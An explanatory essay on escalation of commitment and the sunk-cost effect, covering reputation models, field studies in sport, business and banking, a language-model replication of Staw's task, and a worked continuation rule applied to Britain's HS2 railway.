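Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut showed in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989) that a manager might continue a failing project even after judging it with complete accuracy, whereas self-justification theory treats escalation as a lapse of judgement. In their account, the manager knows more than the owners about how the project is going, and the owners judge the manager's ability from what they see. Stopping would reveal to them that the original choice was poor.

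A simplified version with invented figures shows how the incentive works:

- Half of all managers are able. Able managers pick a good project 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time, so 60% of projects are good.
- Once work starts, only the manager learns whether the project is good. Stopping a bad one would save the owners £10 million, and they would pay the manager a £10,000 bonus for doing so.
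- For each percentage point of confidence that the owners have in the manager's ability, the manager can expect £1,000 in future pay.

Suppose the owners expect managers to stop bad projects. Only 25% of managers with bad projects are able, compared with 67% of those with good ones. The owners therefore see a 25% chance that a manager who stops is able, and a 67% chance for one who says nothing and continues. This difference in reputation is worth about £42,000 in future pay, far more than the bonus, so a manager with a bad project continues.

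The owners can work this out too. Once they expect every manager to continue, they learn nothing from seeing a project continue, and their confidence in the manager stays at 50%. Stopping still reveals a bad project and lowers their confidence to 25%, so a manager who stops gains a £10,000 bonus but loses £25,000 in future pay. Managers therefore continue bad projects to avoid being £15,000 worse off, even though continuing no longer impresses anyone, and the owners lose £10 million on each one.

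Everyone in this example understands sunk costs, so telling managers to ignore past spending would change nothing. A large enough bonus for stopping would change the manager's decision, and so would letting the owners see what the manager sees. If the owners had that information, the manager's reputation would fall to 25% whether or not the project stopped, but stopping would earn the bonus.

The argument depends on failure coming to light slowly. If the project failed publicly a month later, continuing would not protect anyone's reputation for long. Large projects often take long enough to delay that discovery, and the person who approved a railway may have changed jobs before the first train runs. A project team that knows its approved estimate was too low is in much the same position as this manager until it reports the true cost.

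This theory also differs from Staw's because it depends on private information. Self-justification can operate when everyone knows the facts, but the manager in the example continues only because the owners don't know them. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, by Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, reports laboratory evidence that private information contributes to escalation. This evidence supports the theory's account of the manager's incentive, though laboratory experiments can't show how often real managers face it. The theory doesn't explain Staw's result, since the experimenter had supplied the bad figures and the students had no failure to conceal.

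### Why changing course can look incompetent

In the 1989 argument, a manager hides one bad choice. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Prendergast and Stole considered managers who receive new information before each of a series of decisions. Able managers get more accurate information. The owners see the decisions but not the information behind them, so they judge ability from how much the decisions change.

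Suppose a manager must choose the size of a power station. The best size typically differs from the company's usual design by about 100 megawatts in one direction or the other. Each year the manager receives a fresh estimate of the best size. An able manager's estimates are typically wrong by 50 megawatts and a less able manager's by 200. If both weigh their estimates correctly and report honestly, their plans typically change by these amounts:

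| | Able manager | Less able manager |
|---|---|---|
| First year, from the usual design | 89 MW | 45 MW |
| Second year, from the first plan | 30 MW | 37 MW |

An able manager's first estimate is good enough to act on, so they make a larger move at first and need only a small correction in the second year. A less able manager starts cautiously and still has more to learn. An owner should therefore think better of a manager who makes a large first move and worse of one who makes a large revision later.

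Concern for their reputation distorts managers' decisions. New managers make bolder changes than their information supports in order to seem well informed. Established managers revise too little, because a large correction would suggest that their earlier information was poor. They may know that the plan is wrong, but correcting it becomes more awkward with each decision they base on it.

This would produce a responsibility effect even if people didn't deceive themselves. Unlike self-justification, it also predicts that newcomers will overreact. An incoming minister, for example, may cancel a predecessor's sound project to appear decisive. Removing the person who made the first decision is a common proposal for stopping escalation, and Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, found conditional support for it in a working organisation. On this theory,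 though, the new manager would also be biased by the wish to appear decisive.

### Elected politicians and citizens

The experiments so far used students, online workers and people playing managers, whereas the ministers who continue over-budget projects are experienced politicians. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (*American Political Science Review*, 2018), Sheffer and colleagues gave the same kinds of decision task to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more likely to escalate when a decision involved sunk costs. They also favoured a policy more when the researchers presented it as the status quo.

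The result is evidence against the idea that political experience protects people from this error, but it is less useful for explaining why. Persistent people may be more likely to stand for office and win, or years of defending decisions in public may make persistence a habit. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they could not assign people to political careers at random. The questions were hypothetical, so the politicians were less likely to be deliberately protecting their reputations, though they might still have answered as they would in public. Like the student scenarios, the comparison describes a tendency in individuals, not how often governments escalate.

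### A language model in Staw's task

Barkett and colleagues gave versions of Staw's task to o4-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and ran the model 6,500 times in four roles. A language model has no career to protect, so the results describe its allocations and advice, not the motives of people who escalate.

In the first role, the model acted as the investor in Staw's four conditions, 500 times each. It did not escalate its commitment. After bad results, it gave the original division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million when it had made the first choice itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about $14 million in either case. Responsibility thus slightly reduced the amount it gave a failing division, although the prompt also warned the responsible executive that senior management was watching and that the job depended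 on sound judgement. The model followed the latest figures much more closely than the people in the 2025 replication did.

As an adviser, the model commented on a vice-president's plan for the second investment. In 500 runs, it never endorsed putting more money into a division that had done badly. It supported moving money away from a successful division 86% of the time, but away from a failing one only 13% of the time. Those two rates, as published, are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the adviser as rational.

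In the third version, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly after they chose it. They escalated in 46% of runs when one was the vice-president and the other an assistant, and in 99% when they were equals. If this result holds up, discussion between equals greatly increased escalation. But the published average share of money for the consumer division is 46% in one arrangement, 99% in the other and only 49% across all runs, which is impossible with two groups of almost equal size. The 99% figure needs to be independently replicated before anyone relies on it.

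In the last role, the model played a vice-president who had championed one division for more than twenty years and was now watching it decline while its rival gained ground. The character was going through a divorce, owed a child's college fees and feared losing the job. When asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the declining division 69% on average, and at least 60% in 97% of runs.

Barkett and colleagues took this as evidence that a personal stake can produce escalation in a model that otherwise avoids it. However, they did not run this scenario without the personal details, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered, or whether any did. The instructions also told the model that it was a leader confronting sunk costs and concerned about its legacy, which may have prompted it to act out a familiar story. The character also held stock options tied to the declining division,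 so it could profit from propping the division up even without a past decision to defend.

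## What happens outside the laboratory

Companies and governments usually spend most on what they expect to perform best. If a firm keeps its most expensive factory open the longest, its managers may be unwilling to write off the money, or the factory may be its best one. Economists call this an identification problem because both explanations predict the same figures. A researcher can adjust for measured differences in quality, but managers often know things about a factory that aren't in the data.

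Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, counted only four field studies that had gathered many cases and found harmful escalation. In one, supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether the supervisors had hired them. In another, entrepreneurs who had founded a business put more new money into it than those who had bought one. Camerer and Weber pointed out that both results also fit an honest difference of opinion, because people who hire someone or found a firm presumably thought well of the choice from the start and may be slow to change their minds. The other two studies concerned bank loans and basketball players. The basketball study led to a long debate, with researchers in each round trying to rule out an explanation that the previous round had left open.

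### The basketball draft

Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the North American professional league, take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. A team pays an early pick a higher salary and gives up more in the other players it could have chosen. Once the season starts, the coach can see how good each player is and should give the best ones the most playing time, regardless of what the team gave up to get them.

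In *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, Staw and Hoang (1995) studied players drafted in the first two rounds from 1980 to 1986. They used each player's scoring, toughness and quickness in one season to predict his minutes on court in the next, controlling for injuries, trades and the team's record. Players drafted early still got more time than their performance warranted. They also stayed in the league longer and were less likely to be traded.

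Camerer and Weber listed several reasons why a sensible basketball coach might give early draft picks more playing time than their statistics warrant. The weakest teams choose first, so an early pick may join a team that has nobody better. He may also attract fans. Scouts may have noticed abilities that the statistics miss, in which case the team is right to be patient while it finds out how good he is.

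Camerer and Weber tested some of these explanations on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts. When they repeated the original method, they got almost the same result. They then added statistics on each player's substitutes and an independent analyst's ranking of the players before the draft. They also checked whether the effect of draft position disappeared when a player moved to a new team, which had not used a draft choice on him. They had predicted that the effect would vanish once they allowed for all this, but it persisted, though it faded sooner in a player's career.

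Their most demanding test had two steps. The first used past performance and draft position together to predict how well each player should do. The second asked whether draft position still affected his minutes once that prediction was included. Anything useful that draft position revealed about measured ability would already be in the prediction, so an effect that remained would need another explanation. These are the extra minutes per season that came with being chosen one place earlier:

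| Analysis | Second season | Fifth season |
|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| Camerer and Weber, original method | 22 | 11 |
| Camerer and Weber, two-step method | 14 | 2 |

On the original figures, the first player chosen would play almost eight minutes a game more in their second season than an equally good player chosen 29th. The two-step method reduces this gap to just under five minutes. By the fifth season the gap is less than one minute, and the effect is statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

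Even this smaller effect may not come from sunk costs. The team that most overrates a player is the most likely to choose him early, and it may take a few seasons to correct its opinion. Camerer and Weber acknowledged that their results were consistent with such optimism. A team that overplays a player because it still overrates him is making a forecasting error, and would make the same error if he had cost nothing.

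### Players on either side of a threshold

In *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013) used a regression discontinuity design to compare players drafted just before and just after the end of the first round of the NBA draft, where cost changed abruptly but expected quality did not. From 1995, every first-round pick received a three-year guaranteed contract on a fixed pay scale. Second-round picks had to negotiate, usually for much less money and often with no guarantee. If sunk costs matter, playing time should drop sharply between the last pick of the first round and the first pick of the second.

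Among 409 players from the 1995 to 2005 drafts, Leeds and colleagues found no such jump in favour of first-round players. The few statistically significant differences favoured second-round players. They also examined the boundary between the earliest "lottery" picks, which go to teams that missed the play-offs, and the rest of the first round. Pay differs by only about 5% between the two groups, but lottery picks get much more publicity, so extra playing time for them would have suggested psychological more than financial commitment. They found none. They concluded that teams value performance over draft order, as standard economic theory predicts.

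Their estimates are too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion. For second-season players drafted within ten places of the round boundary, being a first-round choice added an estimated 1.8% of the minutes they could have played. The published figures imply a margin of error from about 10% fewer to 13% more of those minutes. The upper end would be over 500 minutes in a full season, a substantial effect. The comparison group is also a problem, because roughly half of second-round choices never play, and those who do may be better than their statistics suggest. If so, they would deserve extra minutes, which could hide a sunk-cost effect among first-round players.

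The same method gave the opposite result in American football. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League* (Keefer, 2017) compared players drafted near the boundary between the first two rounds. First-round players were no more productive but took up more of the team's salary cap, the limit on its total pay. Keefer estimated that 10% more cap value led to 2.7 more games started, at a time when teams played 16 regular-season games a year. The league introduced a pay scale for new players in 2011, and *Did the 2011 Change to NFL Rookie Compensation Alter How Sunk Costs Affect Utilization?* (Keefer, 2021) found an effect of similar size under the new rules.

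Other studies have used current pay instead of draft position. *Performance Feedback Does Not Eliminate the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* examined defensive footballers whose pay changed when they became free to negotiate or moved to another team. A 15% pay rise had as much effect on playing time as five to eleven more solo tackles in the previous season. In basketball, researchers found that when two players performed equally well, the higher-paid one got slightly more playing time (University of Guelph, *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved*, 2019). Hinton, one of the researchers, suspected that teams did not want to look wasteful by leaving expensive players on the bench. However, a player's current salary also reflects what teams now think of him, so studies of current pay face the identification problem again unless something unrelated to his ability changed the salary.

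It isn't clear why the two sports differ. Individual performance may be harder to measure in football, which would give coaches more room to favour an expensive player. The statistics would also miss more of a player's real ability, so some of the apparent bias could be good judgement.

### Random prices for water treatment in Zambia

Researchers who sell a product themselves can set its price at random, whereas sports researchers have to find price differences that arose by chance. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, did this with Clorin, a water purification solution that normally cost about 25 cents. Door-to-door sellers offered it to about 1,260 households, each at a randomly chosen price below the usual one. Households that agreed to buy then got a surprise discount, also random. The researchers later returned to ask about use and test the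 water for chlorine, according to a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation.

Using two prices let the researchers separate the effect of wanting clean water from the effect of having paid for it. A household that accepts a higher offer probably wants clean water more, so it may use more Clorin. Among households that accepted the same offer, the discount changed only what they actually paid. J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, reports that use among buyers rose by about 4% when the offer price rose by 10%. The amount buyers paid after the discount had no detectable effect on use. If the sellers had charged each household its offer price, with no discount, the researchers would have seen households that paid more using more, and could easily have mistaken this for a sunk-cost effect.

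The experiment deals with the identification problem better than any of the sports studies, but it is a poor guide to large projects. Whether to use Clorin is a utilization decision about a tiny sum, and no one's career depends on it. An official deciding whether to fund the next stage of a railway must find new money, and may hope that the finished line will make up for everything spent so far. That hope is central to the explanation from prospect theory, but someone deciding whether to use a bottle of Clorin has little reason to feel it.

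Playing time in basketball is also mostly a utilization decision. Camerer and Weber noted that a coach cannot directly win back a draft choice by giving the player more minutes. They were surprised to find any escalation in basketball, because performance is visible every night and owners often work closely with the managers who choose players. Large projects often have disputed costs and distant owners, which could make escalation worse, so the small effect found in basketball does not rule out a larger one in a project such as a power station.

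### Acquisitions whose price changed after signing

Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, found a source of nearly random costs in decisions that involve far more money. In some mergers, the buyer signs a binding agreement to pay a fixed number of its own shares for each share in the other company. The deal takes effect later, and share price movements in the meantime change the buyer's cost.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 10 million of its own shares for a business when the shares trade at $100 each, making the price $1 billion. If a general rise in the stock market lifts the shares to $110 by the time the deal completes, the buyer pays $1.1 billion. If the market falls and takes them down to $90, it pays $900 million for the same business on the same terms.

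A buyer who pays an extra $200 million for a business usually expects more from it. Here the difference in cost comes from movements in the whole market after the buyer has committed to the deal, so it doesn't reflect the buyer's opinion of this particular business. The buyer's existing shareholders also give up the same fraction of the combined company whatever the cost. If firms still hold on longer to businesses that happened to cost more, the cost itself is a likely reason.

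Guenzel found that firms were less likely to sell or spin off an acquired business when the acquisition had cost them more. Divestiture rates were 8% to 9% lower for deals at the 75th percentile of cost changes than for deals at the 25th. If this is a proportional difference, firms would make about 91 or 92 divestitures where they would otherwise have made 100.

This is probably the best evidence that sunk costs affect large corporate decisions, but it doesn't show how they do so. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in charge, which Guenzel interpreted as a sunk-cost effect within the individual. Concern for reputation could produce the same pattern. If a firm sells a business for $700 million, the purchase looks like a worse mistake if it cost $1.1 billion than if it cost $900 million, and the executive who made it has the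 most to lose. Both the sunk-cost effect and the concern for reputation would be weaker in a successor who had no part in the purchase.

An acquired business also differs from an unfinished project because it already has customers and revenue, and another company may want to buy it. Keeping it may require little new money, while a half-built railway is useless until someone pays to complete it. So Guenzel's result is evidence about holding on to an asset more than about paying to finish a project.

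### New bank executives and old loans

Bank lending is another place to study what happens when the people responsible for a decision leave. A bank that suspects a borrower will not repay has to recognise the loan as a problem and may eventually write it off. Executives who approved the loan have a reason to delay, because a write-off confirms their mistake. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) tested the idea from Staw's 1976 experiment that responsibility keeps people committed. They predicted that banks would recognise and write off more bad loans when senior managers changed. Write-offs were correlated with managerial turnover, which Staw and colleagues took as support for their explanation.

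At least three other explanations would fit the same correlation. Camerer and Weber argued that new managers might hold a lower opinion of the loans. The old managers could have been sincerely optimistic and slow to revise a bad forecast. A bank with many bad loans may also dismiss its executives, so that the losses cause the turnover. Finally, new executives have reputations to build. If they write off doubtful loans in their first year, they can blame their predecessors for the losses, and later results will look better. That could lead to too many write-offs, whereas self-justification theory treats the extra write-offs as a correction.

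A write-off is also not quite the opposite of escalation, because it records a loss on money the bank has already lent. Escalation would involve continuing to lend to the same borrowers, and a write-off does not show whether the previous managers were doing that.

Firms seem readier to accept a loss once the person responsible has gone, both in the evidence on bank turnover and in the acquisitions Guenzel studied. Guenzel's evidence is stronger because the differences in cost came from nearly random price changes, whereas the departures of bank executives were not random.

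### How often software projects escalate

Large software projects are more like railways than basketball players are, because the client has to keep paying to get a finished system. *Identifying and Preventing IS Project Escalation* (Mann and Keil, 1995) cited trade surveys in which 30% to 65% of information systems projects became "runaways". These projects far exceeded their original budgets or schedules, failed to produce an acceptable system and seemed to be out of anyone's control.

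Mann and Keil sought evidence from the auditors who review such projects, since auditors see many projects and have less reason than the managers to defend them. A later survey through ISACA, the auditors' professional association, suggested that 30% to 40% of all information systems projects escalate to some degree. Respondents rated the projects that escalated significantly worse than those that did not, both on implementation and on keeping to budget and schedule.

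These figures roughly indicate that escalation is common but far from universal in software, but they are less reliable as a measurement. Respondents judged projects after the event, and those who knew a project had ended badly may have been more inclined to describe its continuation as escalation. That could also account for part of the difference in results. "Some degree" covers everything from a few extra months of funding to years of waste. A survey also cannot show whether the client would have stopped if the sunk cost had been smaller.

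The researchers also used the ISACA survey to compare four theories, building statistical models from self-justification, prospect theory, the conflict of interest between managers and owners, and the completion effect. Each theory helped to distinguish projects that had escalated from those that had not, but the completion effect did best. This agrees with Conlon and Garland's laboratory results and is ambiguous in the same way, because finishing a nearly complete project may be worth the remaining expense.

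Completion is especially hard to judge in software because a program, unlike a bridge with a missing span, can appear to work long before it does everything the client needs. A team may therefore believe for years that it is almost finished, and want to continue for that reason.

### How much sunk costs could explain

Guenzel's figure gives a rough idea of how a modest sunk-cost effect would change a project's chance of survival over time. Suppose a government reviews a failing project every year and has a 10% chance of cancelling it at each review, so the project has a 35% chance of surviving ten reviews. If a higher sunk cost reduces the annual chance of cancellation by 8.5%, to 9.15%, the chance of survival rises only to 38%. The annual chance of cancellation would have to fall to about 2.2%, a reduction roughly nine times as large, for the chance of survival to reach 80%.

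This illustration uses an invented cancellation rate, and the true effect on large projects could be bigger. Guenzel compared fairly ordinary differences in acquisition prices. A government's spending on a project may go from nothing to £20 billion, and his estimate can't be confidently extrapolated that far. The effect could also be larger where officials hope to recover the whole loss by finishing, or where they can hide a failure from the public.

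The sunk-cost effect could be smaller outside the laboratory than laboratory scenarios suggest. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) reproduced the effect when people answered hypothetical questions, but found the reverse in an experiment with financial incentives, where larger initial investments made people less likely to continue. Estimates of the effect in the NBA shrank as researchers accounted for more alternative explanations, although estimates in football remained large.

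The field evidence makes it unlikely that sunk costs alone keep billion-dollar projects going through years of bad news. Sunk costs could still decide a close case, as Concorde may have been in 1974, but they can hardly explain why Britain and France continued in 1964, when the two governments had spent very little.

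## Why finishing can be the rational choice after a low estimate

A government that ignores the money already spent can still rationally finish a project it should never have begun, as the town council could with its half-built bridge. A low estimate makes this more likely because the cost to complete keeps falling while the true total stays hidden. How long the total must stay hidden before finishing becomes the rational choice depends on five quantities.

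### The continuation rule

Let C be the true total cost of a project, S the amount already spent and B the benefit of the finished work. K is the cancellation cost, and V is the salvage value. Counting only what happens from today:

- Finish: the gain is B − (C − S), because C − S is the cost to complete.
- Stop: the gain is V − K.

Finishing is at least as good as stopping when B − (C − S) ≥ V − K, which rearranges to:

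S ≥ C − B − K + V

Past spending, S, appears in this condition only because each pound spent on useful work leaves a pound less to pay, so the condition doesn't break the economist's rule. If a contractor wastes £100 million on work that someone must redo, S and C both rise by £100 million and the comparison doesn't change. Written without S, the condition for finishing is that the cost to complete is no more than B + K − V.

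Suppose a promoter announces a cost of £2 billion for a project worth £3 billion. The true cost is £5 billion, stopping part-way would cost £0.5 billion, and the unfinished work has no salvage value. On the announced figures the project gains £1 billion. On the true figures it loses £2 billion, and nobody who knew them would start. Once work is under way, the choice looks like this (in billions of pounds, counted from the day of the decision):

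| Already spent | Cost to complete | Finish | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The two options are equal once the funder has spent £1.5 billion, which is 75% of the announced budget but only 30% of the true cost. Beyond that point finishing is better, although the completed project still loses £2 billion overall.

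If the true cost becomes known when the funder has spent £0.5 billion, stopping saves £1 billion compared with finishing. After £1 billion has been spent, stopping saves £0.5 billion, and after £1.5 billion it saves nothing. A promoter who wants the project built therefore only needs to delay disclosure of the true cost, and this can work even if nobody commits the sunk-cost fallacy. An honest forecasting error has the same effect if it is discovered too late.

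Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who in 1981 described a plan to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licences, there would be so much steel and concrete in the ground that "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer called this reasoning irrational, because sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions. They were right about the money already spent, but the steel and concrete also reduce the work left to do, and someone may have to pay to remove them if the plant is abandoned.

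Cancellation costs often grow as work proceeds, which brings the point of no return closer. If stopping in the example cost nothing, finishing would become the better choice only after £2 billion had been spent. If stopping cost 45p for every pound already spent, that point would come at about £1.4 billion. Salvage value delays the point of no return. A funder who could sell the unfinished work for £0.5 billion, enough to cover the whole cancellation cost in the original example, could still sensibly stop until £2 billion had been spent.

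### When the cost to complete is also too low

The rule gives the right answer only if its figures are right, and a project team that misjudged the total may also misjudge what remains. In the example, the funder should pay up to £3.5 billion to finish. Suppose the team says at every annual review that another £1 billion will be enough. The funder is right to approve each request on the figures it has. After ten years it has paid £10 billion for something worth £3 billion, and it should still continue under the rule, which sets no limit on the total because it ignores past spending.

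A milder error does limited damage. If the team always reports half the true cost to complete, the funder will continue whenever the true cost is below £7 billion. It would then finish a project with £6 billion left to pay and lose £3 billion from that point on, although stopping would have cost £0.5 billion.

The funder can guard against this by using past spending to judge the forecast, as Benn did when he increased the Concorde manufacturers' figures. Suppose the team expected the work so far to cost £1 billion and it cost £1.6 billion. If the team now says that £2.5 billion will finish the job, the funder should be prepared for the same overrun, which would bring the cost to £4 billion and favour stopping, even though £2.5 billion would favour finishing.

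The correction should compare the forecast and actual cost of the same completed work, since a team may have spent more than planned because it has built more than planned. An early overrun may also have a cause that will not recur, such as bad ground at one site. Conversely, low tunnelling costs are weak evidence that signalling will be cheap. If a new team's estimate already accounts for the poor record, applying the correction would count that record twice.

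### High Speed 2: one railway, two decisions

Both traps appear in the history of Britain's High Speed 2 (HS2). The original network, with branches to Manchester and Leeds, was to cost £32.7 billion in 2011 prices, according to LBC's *HS2 could cost more than £100bn and may not open until 2039*. By 2020, when construction began, the government expected to spend £35 billion to £45 billion in 2019 prices on the London–Birmingham section alone. According to the National Audit Office, HS2's new chief executive concluded in 2025 that builders had started too soon. An early start raises S before anyone has a reliable figure for C.

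In October 2023 the government cancelled the lines north of Birmingham and continued with the first phase. Under the continuation rule, both choices could be sensible because the two parts were at very different stages. By March 2026 spending on the cancelled phase was only £2.6 billion. The National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024) put the cost of restoring its sites at no more than £100 million, and some of the money had gone on land and property that the government could sell. Almost all the cost of the northern leg was still avoidable. Its prospects were also poor. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport* gives the western leg to Manchester a benefit-cost ratio of 0.7 in July 2022, meaning 70p of benefit for each pound of cost. The ratio for the first phase together with the extension to Crewe was 1.3.

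The Department for Transport's *Continuing investment in HS2 Phase 1* (2023) reports a benefit-cost ratio of between 1.1 and 1.8 for the first phase, from an appraisal that set aside sunk costs and counted avoided restoration costs as a benefit. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the shortened railway very poor value for money, as Sherratt reported in *HS2 'poor value for money' after cuts*. The committee was judging the railway's total cost, whereas the department considered only the cost still to come.

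The decisions were partly linked, however. Without the northern leg, trains must use existing track beyond Birmingham, where the stations are too small for the planned double-length trains. The National Audit Office warns that single-length trains would have fewer seats than the trains now running on that route. Cancelling one part of a network can therefore reduce B for the part that is still built.

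The larger problem with the 2023 appraisal was its estimate of the cost to complete. Officials then expected the first phase to cost £45–54 billion, of which £23 billion had been spent, leaving £22–31 billion. The government's 2026 estimate implies that the remaining cost in 2023 was roughly £48–59 billion, about twice as much. This comparison is rough, because the £23 billion may be in different prices and some of the later increase may have been avoidable. But doubling the cost would have cut a benefit-cost ratio of 1.1–1.8 to about 0.5–0.9. On those figures the government should have stopped, unless it had also underestimated the cost of cancelling.

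### The decision to continue in 2026

In May 2026 the government announced that the first phase would cost £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion in a mixture of past and current prices. It decided to continue. Its two appraisals of that choice produced a surprising pattern:

| Date of decision | Expected total cost (2019 prices) | Benefit-cost ratio of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | £45–54 billion | 1.1–1.8 |
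| May 2026 | £70.9–82.2 billion | 1.5–6.4 |

The expected cost rose by about half, yet the case for continuing became stronger. The appraisals differ in other ways, such as the later one assuming ten trains an hour instead of eight. Still, the continuation rule allows for this result because, between the two decisions, the builders had done much more of the work and the estimated cost of cancelling had risen from about £11 billion to at least £33 billion, though these figures use different price bases.

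The case for the same railway is much weaker when that past spending counts as a cost. Had officials known the current costs when construction began in 2020, the benefit-cost ratio would have been between 0.3 and 0.4, according to the Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026). Even that ratio probably leaves out some spending. According to a Lords answer on Parallel Parliament, the project had spent £7.5 billion in 2015 prices by the end of 2019, and the 2020 appraisal treated much of it as sunk, except for land the government could resell.

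The 2026 decision probably depended on the avoided cost of cancellation. In October 2025, between 53% and 60% of the total cost remained to be spent. Dividing the benefits by only that part would raise the ratio from 0.3–0.4 to roughly 0.5–0.75, ignoring discounting and fare income, which is still below 1. Mark Wild, chief executive of HS2 Ltd, acknowledged that the avoided cost of cancellation had "a big impact" on the ratio.

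Wild set out the estimate in a letter to the department's most senior official. Under current law, as he understood it, HS2 Ltd would have to demolish everything and restore the land. Workers had started 45 viaducts and 132 bridges and excavated 46 miles of tunnel, and removing some of these structures would cost more than building them had. Wild therefore assumed in *HS2 cancellation cost advice* (2026) that Parliament would change the law. Contractors would cap the tunnels, complete some structures far enough to make them stable, and landscape the sites. He estimated that this work would cost 35% to 55% of the money already spent on civil engineering and stations. He then added contract claims and overheads, subtracted expected profits from reselling land, and raised the result by 66% to allow for optimism.

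Cancelling would cost £33 billion to £58 billion in total, compared with £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion to finish the railway. At the midpoints of these ranges, finishing would cost about £9 billion more than cancelling. At the extremes, it would cost £28.7 billion more or £11.2 billion less. A benefit-cost ratio that divides by this small, uncertain difference varies widely, which probably explains why the official range runs from 1.5 to 6.4. The department told the National Audit Office that ministers had relied on advice that the ratio exceeded 1.5, not on the full range.

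The 66% addition deserves more scrutiny than it has received. It follows Treasury guidance for unusual projects at an early stage, and Wild, who considered his figure conservative, pointed out that no Western country had cancelled anything on this scale. If officials applied the addition to the whole sum, the range without it would be about £20 billion to £35 billion. A higher cancellation cost always favours finishing, and HS2 Ltd and the department, which jointly run the project, checked the assumptions themselves. The one part of HS2 that a government has cancelled provides weak evidence that such estimates can be too high, since restoring its sites is trivial work beside filling or capping tunnels. The expected cost of that restoration has fallen by more than half since 2024, to less than £40 million, partly because ministers decided to keep some of the land.

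In *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander (2026), said that cancelling HS2 could cost as much as finishing it and would leave communities living beside useless structures. Both arguments are about the future, as the economist's rule requires. But she also conceded that, after six years of building, about as many years of work remained as when construction began in 2020, and that the government would probably have to spend as much again as it had already spent. This is very nearly the second trap, in which the expected completion date moves back as fast as the work proceeds.

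### Can the new estimate be trusted?

HS2 Ltd has at least used its own record for its estimates this time. Wild told MPs that after five years of civil engineering he knew "how much it costs to move a cubic metre of earth", and that he was very confident in the new range (Lancefield and Mansfield, 2026, *HS2 boss says cost increase is 'terrible news'*). Independent panels, including people who had built other railways, reviewed the figures. A month later, the National Audit Office said the estimates were still highly uncertain.

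The record is most useful for the kind of work that HS2 Ltd has already done, but much of the remaining work is different. The company has yet to install the track, power and signalling or test the trains, and the plans for Euston station are less developed than the rest. It had already underestimated the time needed for testing by three years.

HS2 Ltd's breakdown of the overrun helps show which errors might recur. The company attributes 32% of the increase since 2020 to underestimation, 11% to necessary work that planners had left out, 23% to inefficient building and 34% to inflation. The National Audit Office has not audited these shares. Better management could reduce the inefficiency, and Alexander said the company had built over 10% more than planned in 2025–26 for the same money. But better management cannot remove underestimation from a forecast for work that has not begun.

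If the remaining work cost 25% more than the middle of Wild's range, a fairly modest error, the extra cost of finishing over cancelling would rise from about £9 billion to £22 billion. A ratio based on that difference would fall by more than half. For comparison, the estimate for the whole first phase has roughly doubled since 2020, even after adjusting for inflation.

In late 2026 construction was continuing, though the government still had no settled budget for it. HS2 Ltd expected to finish a detailed cost baseline in spring 2027. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) lists a hearing on 14 September at which MPs were to question Wild and the department about the new costs. The October Budget included a review of rail infrastructure costs and a proposed funding mechanism for Euston, according to the High Speed Rail Group (2026), an industry body.

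Even the northern cancellation was no longer settled. Alexander had announced in January that the government would keep some of the land for a possible new line between Birmingham and Manchester, though she insisted in May that this would not revive HS2. By November Andy Burnham, who had objected to the cancellation, was prime minister, and Vickers reported on plans to restore the route in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (2026). Keeping the land preserves some of what the earlier government spent, but building on it is a separate decision because nearly all of the construction cost is still to come.

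### How rational rescues attract bad projects

If a government always finishes a project once finishing makes sense, promoters can rely on that. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, a term János Kornai coined for state firms that expected the government to cover their losses. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained in 1995 how the problem can arise even when the funder cares only about its money.

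In their model, a funder can't tell good projects from bad ones at the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that every project asks for £1 billion. A good project is then complete and worth £1.5 billion. A bad one turns out to need another £1 billion, and is worth £1.4 billion if finished or nothing if abandoned. Once the funder has spent the first £1 billion, spending the second brings a gain of £0.4 billion, so it finishes the bad project even though it loses £0.6 billion overall.

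The promoters of bad projects benefit if their project is finished and suffer if it is not. They apply because they can predict the second payment. If the funder could bind itself to refuse that payment, they would not apply, and the funder would never have to decide whether to finish a bad project. But a mere threat to refuse isn't credible, since everyone knows that refusing would cost the funder £0.4 billion. If half of all applicants are bad, the funder loses £50 million on the average project and would do better to reject everybody, including the good projects.

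Dewatripont and Maskin argued that splitting the finance among several lenders can make refusal credible. Suppose the first lender can't afford the second payment, and a new lender must provide it in return for most of the proceeds. The first lender then has less reason to monitor the project, so the project is worth less. If its value falls from £1.4 billion to £0.9 billion, nobody will pay £1 billion to finish it, and promoters know this in advance. But the same arrangement can also discourage slow projects that are worth their full cost.

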